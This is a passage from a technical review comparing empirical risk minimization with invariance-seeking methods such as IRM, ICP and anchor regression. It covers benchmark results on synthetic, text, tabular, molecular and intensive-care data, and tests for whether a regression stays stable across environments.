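They added to the problem by comparing the candidate values on a held-out fifth of the training data. The invariant predictor has a higher risk than ERM on data from the training environments because it ignores X₂, so with enough data this procedure should select a weight of 0, which is ERM. IRM's published errors clearly differ from ERM's, so the code may define the weight differently. Under any definition, selecting on data from the training environments favours the candidate closest to ERM.

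An experiment with only two covariates supports this explanation. In *Linear Regression Games*, Ahuja, Shanmugam and Dhurandhar (2020) used a set-up that closely matches the one-dimensional anti-causal example and selected the penalty weight in the same way. ERM's coefficients were (0.34, 0.67), very close to the theoretical (0.331, 0.669). IRM's were (0.63, 0.44), although its target is (1, 0), and this gap can't be due to too many covariates.

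### Invariant causal prediction and a regression game

*Linear Regression Games* also compares more methods on ten covariates. All five structural coefficients of X₁ are 1, so a model that uses no covariates has an error of exactly 5. In the mixed versions, a hidden variable affects Y and X₂ but not X₁. These are the average errors over ten trials with 1,000 samples:

| Setting | ERM | IRM | ICP | Regression game |
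|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal, noise in Y varies | 4.51 | 3.04 | 5.00 | 0.03 |
| Mixed, noise in Y varies | 4.35 | 2.88 | 5.00 | 0.05 |
| Anti-causal, noise in X₂ varies | 1.12 | 0.51 | 0.002 | 0.43 |
| Mixed, noise in X₂ varies | 1.19 | 0.88 | 2.50 | 0.55 |

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) accepted no covariate in the first two rows, as its theory predicts when the noise in Y varies. When only the noise in X₂ varied, ICP was almost exact. In the last row, the average and its spread are consistent with ICP accepting no covariate in half the trials and being nearly exact in the other half.

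When its assumptions fail, ICP sometimes selects the wrong covariates rather than none. In the first setting, its error was about 7.9 with 100 or 250 samples, which is worse than using no covariates, so it must have selected some wrong ones there.

The regression game is the paper's own method. Each environment chooses a vector of coefficients, with every entry between −2 and 2, to minimize its own risk, and the model uses the sum of the two vectors. If the environments' least-squares coefficients for a covariate differ, the environments push that coefficient in opposite directions until one of them reaches its limit. The paper proves that, if such covariates are uncorrelated with the others, the game settles on the smaller of the two least-squares coefficients when they have the same sign, and on zero when they have opposite signs.

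The benchmark makes it easy for the game to do well in the first two rows. In the two-covariate example, the game's exact solution is (0.962, 0.038), which is the least-squares solution for the quieter environment, where X₂ is mostly noise. An analyst could get the same answer by discarding the noisier environment, but the experiments do not include this obvious baseline. The game also needs a fair amount of data. With 100 samples, its error was about 8 in the third setting and 10 in the fourth, far above ERM's.

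### The coloured digits

The classification versions do report test error. They use the handwritten digits described earlier, with labels that separate high digits (5 to 9) from low ones. The covariate-shift version keeps the original labels and links them to colour through the selection step. For the other three, Ahuja and colleagues made a quarter of the labels wrong and set the colour as follows:

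- **Hidden confounding:** the colour shows whether the label is wrong.
- **Anti-causal:** the colour shows the label itself.
- **Mixed:** the colour shows the label with probability 80%, and otherwise whether the label is wrong.

The colour was then switched with a probability of 10% in one training environment, 20% in the other and 90% in the test environment. In the confounded version, colour alone carries no information about the label, but it indicates whether the digit's shape is a reliable predictor of the label.

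The table gives the test errors with 60,000 images, averaged over ten trials. The last two columns give the theoretical errors of a model that ignores colour and of one that uses colour optimally for the pooled training data.

| Setting | ERM | IRM | Ignoring colour | Best use of colour in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 8.2% | 9.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Hidden confounding | 67.6% | 44.9% | 25% | 90% |
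| Anti-causal | 72.0% | 32.8% | 25% | 90% |
| Mixed | 59.7% | 32.8% | 25% | about 58% |

The last column is lower in the mixed version because the two links oppose each other for high digits. The best model of the training data therefore uses colour only for low digits.

IRM's advantage is much larger here than in the regressions. All the candidate penalty weights were at least 10,000, so choosing among them on training-domain data could not bring IRM close to ERM. But IRM needed a lot of data. With 1,000 or 5,000 images, it was within two percentage points of ERM in the last three settings. Even with 60,000 images, its error in the confounded version was only slightly lower than from guessing. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that spurious correlations from a confounder are harder to remove and may take more data.

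ERM also trained for longer, making 100 passes through the data while IRM made roughly ten (1,000 steps). Since a quarter of the labels were wrong, the longer training may have led ERM to memorize more of the wrong ones. Part of the gap between the methods could therefore come from the length of training rather than the objective.

### A regression benchmark from mechanics

Yuan and colleagues' simulated blocks of material are a harder test of covariate shift. They compared ERM with IRM, V-REx and inter-gradient alignment (IGA), which penalizes differences between the environments' risk gradients. They tested a simple neural network and a convolutional one, the type usually applied to images, on blocks that contained either digits or letters. The training environments had stiffness values of 100 and 90.

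The table gives the root mean squared error of the average prediction from 15 training runs. In the training data, the standard deviation of the target is about 46 for digits and 86 for letters.

| Data and network | ERM, stiffness 75 | Best alternative | ERM, stiffness 50 | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, simple | 55.5 | 39.9 (IRM) | 92.5 | 44.2 (IRM) |
| Digits, convolutional | 22.5 | 8.8 (V-REx) | 35.8 | 7.9 (V-REx) |
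| Letters, simple | 87.2 | 52.2 (IGA) | 167.6 | 95.0 (IGA) |
| Letters, convolutional | 80.8 | 30.3 (IGA) | 162.5 | 54.3 (IGA) |

At a stiffness of 50, ERM's error was about twice the target's standard deviation in three of the four rows, so predicting the training average would probably have been more accurate.

This is consistent with the result that ERM and IRM are equivalent under covariate shift, because that result assumes that the same inputs can occur in every environment, which is not the case here. The difference between 100 and 90 provides some evidence that the exact stiffness matters little, which the invariance-seeking methods can use but ERM cannot, because it does not use the environment labels.

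Yuan and colleagues then reduced the stiffness to 25 and 10, where the digit itself starts to deform. By the strict definition this is still covariate shift, with inputs even further from the training data, but they call it a mechanism shift because a different physical process now dominates. For digits, the convolutional network had errors of 42.9 and 31.2 with ERM, compared with 7.7 and 10.6 with V-REx.

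Invariance-seeking methods did better here than in most of the other results in this section, but the best method varies from row to row, and an analyst would have to choose one in advance. Yuan and colleagues did not use test data for tuning, but they excluded penalty weights too small to visibly affect training, so tuning could not effectively select ERM.

### Shortcuts in text

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald et al., 2026) is a more recent comparison, on text classification rather than regression. Grunenwald and colleagues gave a model a shortcut, a spurious feature that is easy to learn, and varied how the shortcut arose. The three datasets were Amazon book reviews (helpful or not), AG News articles (four topics) and IMDB plot descriptions (thriller or romance). They regard the first two tasks as causal, because the text determines the label, and the third as anti-causal,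 because the genre shapes the text.

The three mechanisms were:

- **A feature generated by the label.** They inserted a code word before common words such as "the" and "of". The code word matched the label in 70% of texts in one training environment and 90% in the other, and never in the test set.
- **Confounding.** A hidden variable influenced both the label and the code word. The code word misreported this variable 1% and 10% of the time in training, and always in the test set.
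- **Selection bias.** They chose texts so that an existing feature, such as a review's star rating or a text's length, agreed with the label in 70% and 90% of cases in training, and never in the test set.

A pretrained language model, DistilBERT, turned each text into 768 numbers, and ERM and IRM trained only a linear classifier on top. The accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs, were:

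| Mechanism | Dataset | ERM, shortcut as in training | IRM, shortcut as in training | ERM, shortcut inverted | IRM, shortcut inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | Amazon | 81.4 | 75.8 | 11.7 | 67.2 |
| Label-generated | AG News | 81.0 | 76.9 | 41.7 | 79.8 |
| Label-generated | IMDB | 81.2 | 79.0 | 14.7 | 72.8 |
| Confounding | Amazon | 86.9 | 83.3 | 50.1 | 63.8 |
| Confounding | AG News | 86.2 | 74.5 | 24.4 | 69.9 |
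| Confounding | IMDB | 74.0 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 69.1 |
| Selection bias | Amazon | 84.3 | 78.8 | 54.4 | 72.1 |
| Selection bias | AG News | 92.6 | 88.1 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| Selection bias | IMDB | 79.4 | 71.6 | 20.9 | 70.1 |

IRM was more accurate in all nine cases when the shortcut was inverted, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but less accurate by 2.2 to 11.7 points when the shortcut worked as in training. On a mixture of the two, IRM would have the higher overall accuracy once the share of inverted examples passed a threshold, which ranges from 4% to 36% depending on the row.

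IRM also helped with selection bias in the reviews, unlike in the coloured digits, where the image determines the label. A review's text doesn't fully determine whether readers find it helpful, so selecting on the label changes the relation between text and label.

Grunenwald and colleagues conclude that the origin of a shortcut matters less than whether the training environments reveal that it is unstable. Their evidence fits this, but they built the environments to reveal this instability. The two training environments differ mainly in the strength of the shortcut, and the test set reverses the shortcut completely. They also kept the class proportions constant, which rules out label shift. When they made the two training environments more alike, IRM's advantage shrank.

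The choice of penalty weight is a more serious concern. The benchmarks used λ = 100 because it gave the best or nearly the best accuracy on inverted data in most trial runs. An analyst without such data could not choose λ this way. The results of that search also conflict with the table above. ERM outperformed IRM in every confounding case at all four values of λ, although the accompanying text describes IRM as consistently better. The search averaged over shortcuts of different strengths, which may explain part of the difference, but IRM's advantage under confounding is less certain than it appears in the table.

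The search also showed that ERM relies on the shortcut mostly when the real signal is weak. On AG News with code words generated from the labels, when all training labels were correct, accuracy on inverted data was 80.7% for ERM and 73.3% for IRM. With a quarter of the labels wrong, ERM fell to 30.9% and IRM rose to 80.5%.

Two further experiments used less artificial shortcuts. In the first, the model had to tell two professions apart, such as physician and nurse, from short biographies. The person's gender matched the profession's majority in 99% of cases in one training environment, 80% in the other, and none in the test set. As before, a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Averaged over ten pairs of professions, accuracy was 43% for ERM and 79% for IRM. For attorneys and paralegals, the most similar pair, accuracy was 8% for ERM and only 47% for IRM.

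The second experiment put actors' names into film reviews, with Morgan Freeman as a sign of a positive review and Adam Sandler of a negative one. With λ = 100, IRM raised accuracy on reviews with a misleading name from 57% to 67%, but lowered it on unaltered reviews from 76% to 72%. This strong penalty did worse than ERM on a test set that combined unaltered reviews with reviews containing helpful and misleading names (70.4% against 73.9%), while a weaker penalty of λ = 10 did slightly better (74.5%). The names still affected IRM's predictions. A misleading name lowered its accuracy on negative reviews by 15 points and raised it on positive ones by 5. These changes partly cancel, so their average understates the effect of the names.

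## What tests on real data found

On real data, ERM is hard to beat almost everywhere, and researchers disagree about why. In theory, ERM should do at least as well as IRM when only the covariates shift, and IRM should do better when a spurious correlation no longer holds. Most of the evidence comes from classification, and only a few studies cover regression.

### Regression on ships, weather and molecules

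Kolesnikov (2023), in *Wild-Tab*, compared ten methods, including ERM, on three large regression datasets. In two of them, one real and one synthetic, the model predicts the power a cargo ship uses. Each has about 550,000 observations of ten covariates. In the third, the model predicts air temperature from 123 weather variables, with 4.4 million observations. The shifted test data come from a later period, with different wind speeds for the ships and different climates for the weather.

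These are the mean absolute errors on the shifted test data:

| Method | Ship power, synthetic (kW) | Ship power, real (kW) | Temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 932 | 1,576 | 1.741 |
| IRM | 934 | 1,782 | 1.737 |
| V-REx | 1,094 | 1,628 | 1.739 |
| Group DRO | 934 | 1,784 | 1.734 |
| Best of the ten | 916 | 1,531 | 1.734 |

ERM's errors were much higher under the shifts than on test data from familiar conditions, where they were 875, 996 and 1.353. The best method improved on ERM by at most 3%, and it was a different method in each test. The method that did best on the real ship data, a version of IRM that also compresses the features, did worst on the synthetic ship data.

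For each method, Kolesnikov tried 20 random configurations and picked the one with the lowest error on validation data from shifted conditions. This should suit invariance-seeking methods better than validation on familiar data, but it only helps if the validation shift resembles the test shift. The two shifts differed in the real ship data, where ERM's error on the shifted validation data was 628 kW, lower than on familiar data and well under half its error on the shifted test data.

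Yin, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression*, predicted properties of molecules, which the model receives as graphs of atoms and bonds. In their main dataset, the target is a measure of solubility, and the test molecules differ from the training ones in size or in core structure (the scaffold). Each type of difference comes in a covariate-shift version and a concept-shift version, in which a spurious correlation from the training data breaks. The mean absolute errors on the shifted data were:

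| Shift | ERM | IRM | V-REx | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold, covariate shift | 0.166 | 0.231 | 0.156 | 0.105 |
| Size, covariate shift | 0.233 | 0.584 | 0.228 | 0.148 |
| Scaffold, concept shift | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.127 | 0.052 |
| Size, concept shift | 0.141 | 0.134 | 0.129 | 0.058 |

IRM did much worse than ERM under covariate shift, and as well as ERM or slightly better under concept shift. This roughly matches the predicted ranking, although IRM's one gain is small.

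On three further datasets about chemical reactions, IRM's error was 2.6 to 7.2 times ERM's even on data from the training distribution, which suggests that its training went wrong. Yin and colleagues gave all methods the same hyperparameters (the settings an analyst fixes before training) to make the comparison fair, but this may have made it unfair to IRM, which is very sensitive to its penalty weight.

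The last column shows results for the paper's own method, which learns to split each molecule into a causal and a spurious part. Unlike earlier methods of this kind, it allows for the spurious part to be predictive. For example, a molecule's weight does not make it toxic but correlates strongly with toxicity. The method's errors were lower than ERM's by 36% to 59% on shifted data and by about as much (44% to 62%) on unshifted data, so it may just be a better model of molecules, rather than one that copes better with shifts.

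### Anchor regression in intensive care

The strongest recent result in favour of a causality-inspired method comes from *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, which uses data on 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases. Its two regression tasks are to predict a patient's blood lactate 4 hours ahead and blood creatinine 24 hours ahead. Its two classification tasks are to predict circulatory failure and kidney failure.

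Hidden confounding is a plausible problem here. Doctors give severely ill patients drugs that raise blood pressure, so the use of these drugs is associated with a higher risk of death. The strength of this association depends on each hospital's prescribing policy, but the drugs' effect on blood pressure should be similar across hospitals.

The main experiments trained models on six databases and tested them on three other, unusual ones: one from a group of Chicago-area hospitals with sparser records, one from a Chinese children's hospital, and one from a Chinese hospital whose patients all had suspected infections. Anchor regression and its tree-based version improved predictions in new environments, particularly those least like the training data.

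The theory predicts this pattern. Hospitals with different equipment, policies and patients probably differ in their average measurements, the kind of difference anchor regression needs.

### Causal covariates against all covariates

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the idea behind invariant prediction more directly, without relying on an algorithm to find the causes. For 16 classification tasks, they used existing research to sort the covariates into groups. In the diabetes task, where the environments are racial groups, the groups looked like this:

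- **Causal:** education and former smoking, among others, which affect the risk of diabetes and which diabetes could hardly affect.
- **Arguably causal:** the causal covariates plus others such as obesity, which raises the risk of diabetes but can also result from insulin treatment.
- **Anti-causal:** high blood pressure and heart disease, which diabetes makes more likely.

In all 16 tasks, models that used every covariate were more accurate than models that used only the causal ones, in both old and new environments. Their accuracy also dropped no more than that of the causal-only models between old and new environments. Adding anti-causal covariates to the causal ones improved accuracy in new environments, even though IRM is meant to avoid relying on anti-causal covariates. IRM and V-REx typically did about as well as standard models limited to causal or arguably causal covariates.

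The comparison puts the causal models at a disadvantage because Nastl and Hardt defined causes so strictly. In two hospital tasks, only 5 of 7,491 covariates qualified. A model with five covariates would outperform one with thousands only under a very large shift, whatever the covariates' causal roles. But the arguably causal sets were much larger (1,445 covariates in those two tasks), and models using them also did no better than models using all the covariates. In simulations, Nastl and Hardt found that causal covariates give the best accuracy in new environments only after a strong shift. They accept the theory but doubt that typical tabular datasets meet its assumptions.

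The more recent *CAFE* (2026) found evidence that causal knowledge can help. It uses an approximate causal graph to guide how it builds new covariates from existing ones. On US census data, its models kept 91.4% to 95.2% of their original performance when moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. A method that builds covariates from correlations did worse than the raw covariates in two of the three shifts. These results are compatible with those of Nastl and Hardt, because *CAFE* uses causal structure as soft guidance. Causal knowledge may be more useful for building covariates than for deciding which ones to drop.

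### Are the shifts mostly covariate shift?

Earlier tests also found ERM competitive. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) found no method that systematically outperformed it on image datasets, and *ODP-Bench* (2025) still states that no current algorithm has shown a significant improvement over it. The intensive-care study is a partial exception, but the general pattern needs an explanation.

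The simplest explanation is that most benchmarks contain covariate shift, where ERM is already the right method. Ye, Li and colleagues (2022) examined this for image classification in *OoD-Bench* by measuring two kinds of shift. Let z be a feature that does not determine the label, such as the background of a photo, with density p(z) in training and q(z) in testing.

- **Diversity shift** comes from the set S of feature values that occur in only one of the two datasets: D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz.
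- **Correlation shift** comes from the set T of values that occur in both but have a different relation to the label y: D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z)q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz.

Both measures range from 0 to 1. If every training image is a photo and every test image is a sketch, image style has a diversity shift of 1. In the coloured digits of Arjovsky and colleagues, the colour agrees with the label in 85% of training images on average and 10% of test images, which gives a correlation shift of 0.75 and no diversity shift. Diversity shift resembles covariate shift without overlap, while correlation shift occurs when a confounded or anti-causal link changes.

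On real images, z is unknown. Ye and colleagues therefore trained a network to tell the two datasets apart and used the features it learned. Most benchmarks turned out to have mainly one kind of shift. The test accuracies in per cent were:

| Data | ERM | IRM | V-REx | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity shift, average of four datasets | 70.5 | 70.3 | 70.0 | 68.9 |
| Correlation shift, coloured digits | 29.9 | 60.2 | 56.3 | 32.5 |
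| Correlation shift, CelebA (faces) | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.3 | 87.5 |
| Correlation shift, NICO (animals and vehicles) | 72.1 | 73.3 | 71.5 | 71.0 |

The ranking of methods does depend on the kind of shift, but IRM's predicted lead over ERM under correlation shift is hard to see in photographs. Averaged over the three datasets with correlation shift, IRM reaches 73.0% and ERM 63.1%. This lead comes from the coloured digits, an artificial dataset into which researchers built an extreme correlation shift. On the two photo datasets alone, IRM averages 79.4% and ERM 79.7%.

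Some benchmark designers prefer covariate shift. *NICO++* (2023) presents its high covariate shift and low concept shift as evidence that it is a better test than earlier datasets. A method designed for changes in the relationship between inputs and outcome is unlikely to show much benefit on such data.

Tabular data look quite different. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced WhyShift, a benchmark of five classification datasets from US census and traffic records. They ran 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations and examined how much of each loss in accuracy came from a change in P(Y given X).

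The method they used comes from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023). If the covariates have density p in the old data and q in the new, it defines a shared density s(x) proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), which is high only where both datasets have plenty of cases. Let r_old(x) and r_new(x) be a model's expected loss at x in the two places. The increase in its average loss is then

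[E_s r_old − E_p r_old] + [E_s r_new − E_s r_old] + [E_q r_new − E_s r_new].

The middle bracket compares the two places at the same covariate values, so it measures the change in P(Y given X). The other two brackets measure the effect of the change in covariates.

| Task and shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share from P(Y given X) | R² between old and new accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips, New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
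| Income, California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving home, Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents, California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger → older people (constructed) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Among 169 pairs of places or years with a drop of more than 8 points, changes in P(Y given X) were the main cause in 80% according to the paper's introduction and 87% according to a later section. Liu and colleagues had to construct a strong example of pure covariate shift, which is in the last row of the table.

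These shares may overstate the problem, because the middle bracket also grows when Y becomes noisier in the new place, even though no other model would predict better there. Still, it would be hard to attribute most of these losses to covariate shift, so covariate shift does not explain why ERM does well on tabular data. WhyShift also does not show how IRM would have done, because its comparison concentrates on tree ensembles, DRO, and methods for imbalanced data and fairness.

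### Do the benchmarks leave the spurious link intact?

A relationship can change without hurting a model that relies on it. If the planner's electricity bills predict use slightly better in the new towns, P(Y given X) has changed, but a model that uses the bills will do better there.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most popular benchmarks fail to expose a model's reliance on spurious features. On these benchmarks, models that are more accurate on familiar data are usually also more accurate on new data, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. If spurious links broke badly in the test data, the models that exploit them most should do better on familiar data and worse on new data. Salaudeen and colleagues derived conditions under which a shift exposes this reliance, and showed that the pattern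 disappears when those conditions hold. The pattern was still present in most of the leading datasets they checked.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a failure that benchmarks can miss. A model meant to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays had learned to detect the chest tubes that doctors insert after diagnosis. This anti-causal shortcut works on test sets where most patients with collapsed lungs have already been treated, but fails on untreated patients, for whom a correct diagnosis matters most.

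Averages can hide such failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the test data of widely used benchmarks for subsets on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data have lower accuracy on new data. Some of the subsets they found made up more than half of the test set. Because the search favours examples that fit this pattern, the size of a subset does not show how common the problem is. But the examples within each subset also had something recognizable in common, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

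*Spawrious* (2023) had already argued that existing benchmarks rarely reverse the correlations in their training data. In one satellite-image dataset, the test images are several years newer than the training images. Other benchmarks, such as the usual hair-colour task on CelebA, have a spurious correlation but no unseen test environment.

Invariance-seeking methods do not always win easily when the test data reverse a spurious correlation. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* found that IRM did win on text, but with a penalty weight chosen on reversed data. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial spurious correlations to clinical data. The invariance-seeking methods clearly outperformed ERM only when the correlation was so strong that ERM relied on it completely and did worse than chance after the reversal. Even then, they did much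 worse than an ordinary model trained without the artificial correlation. Better benchmarks would probably reveal more failures of ERM, but would not by themselves produce a method that avoids them.

### Are causes of the target missing?

The invariant predictor needs a set of covariates whose relation to Y is stable. If an important cause of Y is missing from the data and its distribution changes, there may be no such set. Liu and colleagues suspect this is why P(Y given X) changes so often in tabular data. A person's income, for instance, depends on local economic and political conditions that a census form does not record. A photo usually contains everything needed to name the object in it, which would explain why P(Y given X) changes less often in image benchmarks.

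Missing causes would also explain why anti-causal covariates help. Take the one-dimensional anti-causal example, in which ERM predicts use with 0.331X₁ + 0.669X₂. Suppose income was the same in both trial towns, so that nobody noticed its effect, but is higher in a new town and raises everyone's use by t. Then Y = X₁ + t + N_Y and X₂ = Y + N₂. With σₑ² = 1, the risks in the new town are

- t² + 1 for floor area alone, and
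- 0.331² · (t² + 1) + 0.669² ≈ 0.11t² + 0.56 for ERM.

For t = 2, that is 5.00 against 1.00. The bill reflects the higher use, whatever caused it, so including it corrects two thirds of the error from the missing cause. Floor area does not reflect the change. This fits the advice of Reddy and colleagues to keep proxies for a hidden variable, as long as the equation for the bill stays the same.

Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, consider the case where the environment acts directly on the target, for example because hospitals use different criteria for the same diagnosis. In general, no invariant predictor then exists. They propose to give each environment its own random shift, γₑ, with mean zero. For regression with Gaussian noise, the model is

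Y = βᵀf(X) + γₑ + noise,

where f is a neural network. The prediction for a new environment is βᵀf(X), because the best guess for an unknown γₑ is zero.

Their aim is a low average risk over environments drawn from one population, not a low worst-case risk. This also helps explain why ERM does well on benchmarks that report average performance on fairly typical new environments. Under squared error, the best predictor for this aim is the expected value of Y given X over the whole population of environments, and ERM approaches this predictor as the number of training environments grows.

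The regression results are simulated, but the model was also tested on four real classification tasks, predicting whether molecules are active in a laboratory test. Its accuracy ranged from 77% to 91%, compared with 65% to 81% for ERM and 65% to 86% for IRM. I would treat these figures with caution.

On two of the four tasks, the model's accuracy was the same to three decimal places in every repetition, as if it always predicted the more common class. If so, a constant forecast would have had a slightly lower log loss on both (0.46 instead of 0.51 on one, and 0.39 instead of 0.43 on the other).

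### Are the invariance-seeking methods badly tuned?

IRM's worst results seem to be failures of training. The clearest case is the reaction datasets of Yin and colleagues, where IRM could not even fit the training distribution. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had warned that published comparisons were unfair because they used different datasets, networks and selection criteria. Later benchmarks adopted a common search procedure, but such a procedure can still favour some methods. Nastl and Hardt ran 50 trials per method and selected the model with the highest accuracy on data from the training environments, which favours models close to ERM.

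The type of model matters too. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2025) introduces random forests for regression that minimize the largest risk among the training environments, as group DRO also aims to do. In a simulated example, the squared distance from the ideal function was 2.3 for this method, 7.0 for an ordinary random forest and 11.9 for group DRO with a neural network. Some of group DRO's poor results may therefore be due to the neural networks rather than the objective. On real data, Freni and colleagues say only that their method may improve worst-case predictions.

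Better tuning alone is unlikely to reverse the overall result, though. On CelebA, IRM was less accurate than ERM even when Ye and colleagues selected models using data from the test environment, which an analyst would not have in practice.

### Telling the explanations apart

The four explanations are compatible, and each may be right for some datasets. They do make different predictions:

| Explanation | What one should find if it is right |
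|---|---|
| Mostly covariate shift | At the same covariate values, a model's error is the same in the old and new environments |
| Spurious link left intact | ERM loses its lead on the test cases where the link breaks |
| Missing causes | The relation between Y and its recorded causes changes, and recording another cause makes it stable |
| Poor tuning | IRM beats ERM once the analyst tunes both on labelled data from the test environment |

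Well-tuned alternatives to ERM rarely beat it by much. On present evidence, the best explanation seems to be that causes are missing from the data in tabular problems, and that spurious links still hold in the test data in image problems. Poor tuning explains why IRM sometimes does terribly, but not why well-tuned methods improve so little on ERM.

The accuracy-on-the-line pattern was weak in the WhyShift tasks where P(Y given X) changed most. Either a broken spurious link or a missing cause could weaken the pattern, and if a cause is missing, there may be no invariant predictor to find. A weak pattern alone therefore doesn't show that a task is a good test for invariance-seeking methods.

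To see where the relationship changes, Liu and colleagues fitted one model to the old data and one to the new, weighting each towards the kinds of people found in both datasets. They then used a small decision tree to find the groups for which the models disagree most. For California and Puerto Rico, these were college graduates in business, management and education jobs. An analyst could then look for factors that affect pay in those jobs but are missing from the census, and check whether adding them makes the relationship stable. For future benchmarks, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend natural interventions such as a pandemic, which can break a spurious link without anyone having to design the change.

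## Choosing a method when the setting is unknown

An analyst rarely knows in advance which equations will change between environments. Labelled data from several environments can rule out some possibilities, but the analyst is unlikely to have data that can tell the remaining ones apart.

### Testing whether a regression is stable

The planner has meter readings from two towns and could check whether use has the same relation to the covariates in both. An ordinary test of whether two samples have the same distribution is unsuitable because, as *Distance and Kernel-Based Measures for Global and Local Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Testing* (2022) points out, the distributions of the covariates may differ even if P(Y given X) does not.

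*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015), the paper behind ICP, describes a quick test for any chosen set of covariates:

1. Fit one linear regression of Y on those covariates to the pooled data.
2. Compute the residuals and group them by environment.
3. Compare the mean of each environment's residuals with the mean of all the others (a t-test), and do the same for the variances (an F-test).
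4. Multiply the p-values by the number of environments, take the smaller of the two results and double it.
5. Reject the set if the final value is below a chosen level, such as 0.05.

For example, let Y = X₁ + N_Y and X₂ = Y + N₂, where N_Y has variance 1 in both towns. X₁ and N₂ each have variance 1 in the first town and 4 in the second.

| Covariates | Pooled fit | Residual variance, town 1 | Residual variance, town 2 |
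|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Floor area | X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Bill | 0.58X₂ | 0.69 | 2.23 |
| Both | 0.71X₁ + 0.29X₂ | 0.59 | 0.84 |

Only floor area should pass the test. With 500 households per town, the F-test for the last row would typically give a p-value of about 0.0001, or 0.0004 after the corrections. With 50 per town, it would be about 0.2, and the planner would probably miss the change. In a small sample, passing the test is therefore weak evidence of stability.

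The quick test can also fail in large samples. Suppose use rose by 1 per unit of home area in one town and fell by 1 in the other. If home area varied equally in both towns, the pooled slope would be zero and the residuals would have the same mean and variance in each. A slower version of the test would catch this, because it fits the regression without one environment and checks whether the prediction errors in that environment are larger than expected by chance. That version assumes Gaussian noise. *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (2019) describes another test that simulates the distribution of the rescaled residuals and works with any test statistic.

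Even the right set of predictors can fail these tests if Y is noisier in some towns than in others. A planner who needs only point predictions should instead compare the towns' coefficients, using standard errors that allow for unequal noise.

Several sets of covariates may pass. If the two towns differed only in the sizes of their homes, floor area alone would pass, and so would floor area with the bill. ICP would then drop the bill, which is sensible for finding causes but raises the prediction risk from 0.5 to 1. In *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) recommend the stable blanket, which is the invariant set with the most information about Y. They study people who change their covariates in response to a model, such as drivers who want a cheaper insurance quote. They prove that the stable blanket predicts at least as well as the causes of Y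 alone for two common kinds of objective these people might have.

The tests above assume linearity. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) proved that some such assumption is unavoidable when the covariates are continuous. A test of whether P(Y given X) is equal in two samples cannot detect any difference better than chance if it has to be valid for every continuous distribution. Roughly, no two homes have exactly the same floor area, so an extremely jagged relation shared by both towns could always explain an apparent difference. The proof builds on a similar result about conditional independence in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018). *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) lists assumptions that make testing possible, including a known parametric model, shape restrictions, and smoothness.

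### What one environment cannot show

With a single Gaussian environment, every set of covariates passes a stability test, because there is nothing to compare. The causal graph is no easier to recover. Suppose the planner has one covariate, X, and considers two models:

- **Confounded:** Y = H + N_Y and X = H + N_X, where H and both noise terms have variance 1.
- **Anti-causal:** X = Y/2 + N, where Y has variance 2 and N has variance 1.5.

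In both models, X and Y have variance 2 and covariance 1. These values fully determine a zero-mean Gaussian distribution, so the two joint distributions are identical and no amount of data from this town can distinguish the models. Reversing the direction of the anti-causal model gives a causal model, Y = X/2 plus noise of variance 1.5, that also has this distribution.

The models all give X/2 as the best prediction in this town, but they give different predictions for other towns. Suppose a survey of a new town finds that X has a variance of 2.5.

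| What has changed | Best slope for predicting Y from X | Slope of X on Y |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y, and X varies more | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Y causes X, and Y varies more | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| H causes both, and H varies more | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Y or H causes X, and X is noisier | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Meter readings from the new town would be evidence about the graph. If the slope for predicting Y rises to 0.80 while the slope of X on Y stays at 0.50, the simplest explanation is that Y causes X. This is not proof, because the confounded model gives the same slopes if the variances of H, N_Y and N_X change to 2, 2 and 0.5. But that would take three separate changes, while the anti-causal model requires only one. The inference assumes that few equations change at a time.

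In the last row, the planner cannot tell the anti-causal model from the confounded one, even with labelled data from both towns. The planner needs outside knowledge, for instance that the utility company calculates X from the meter reading.

### Splitting a drop in performance

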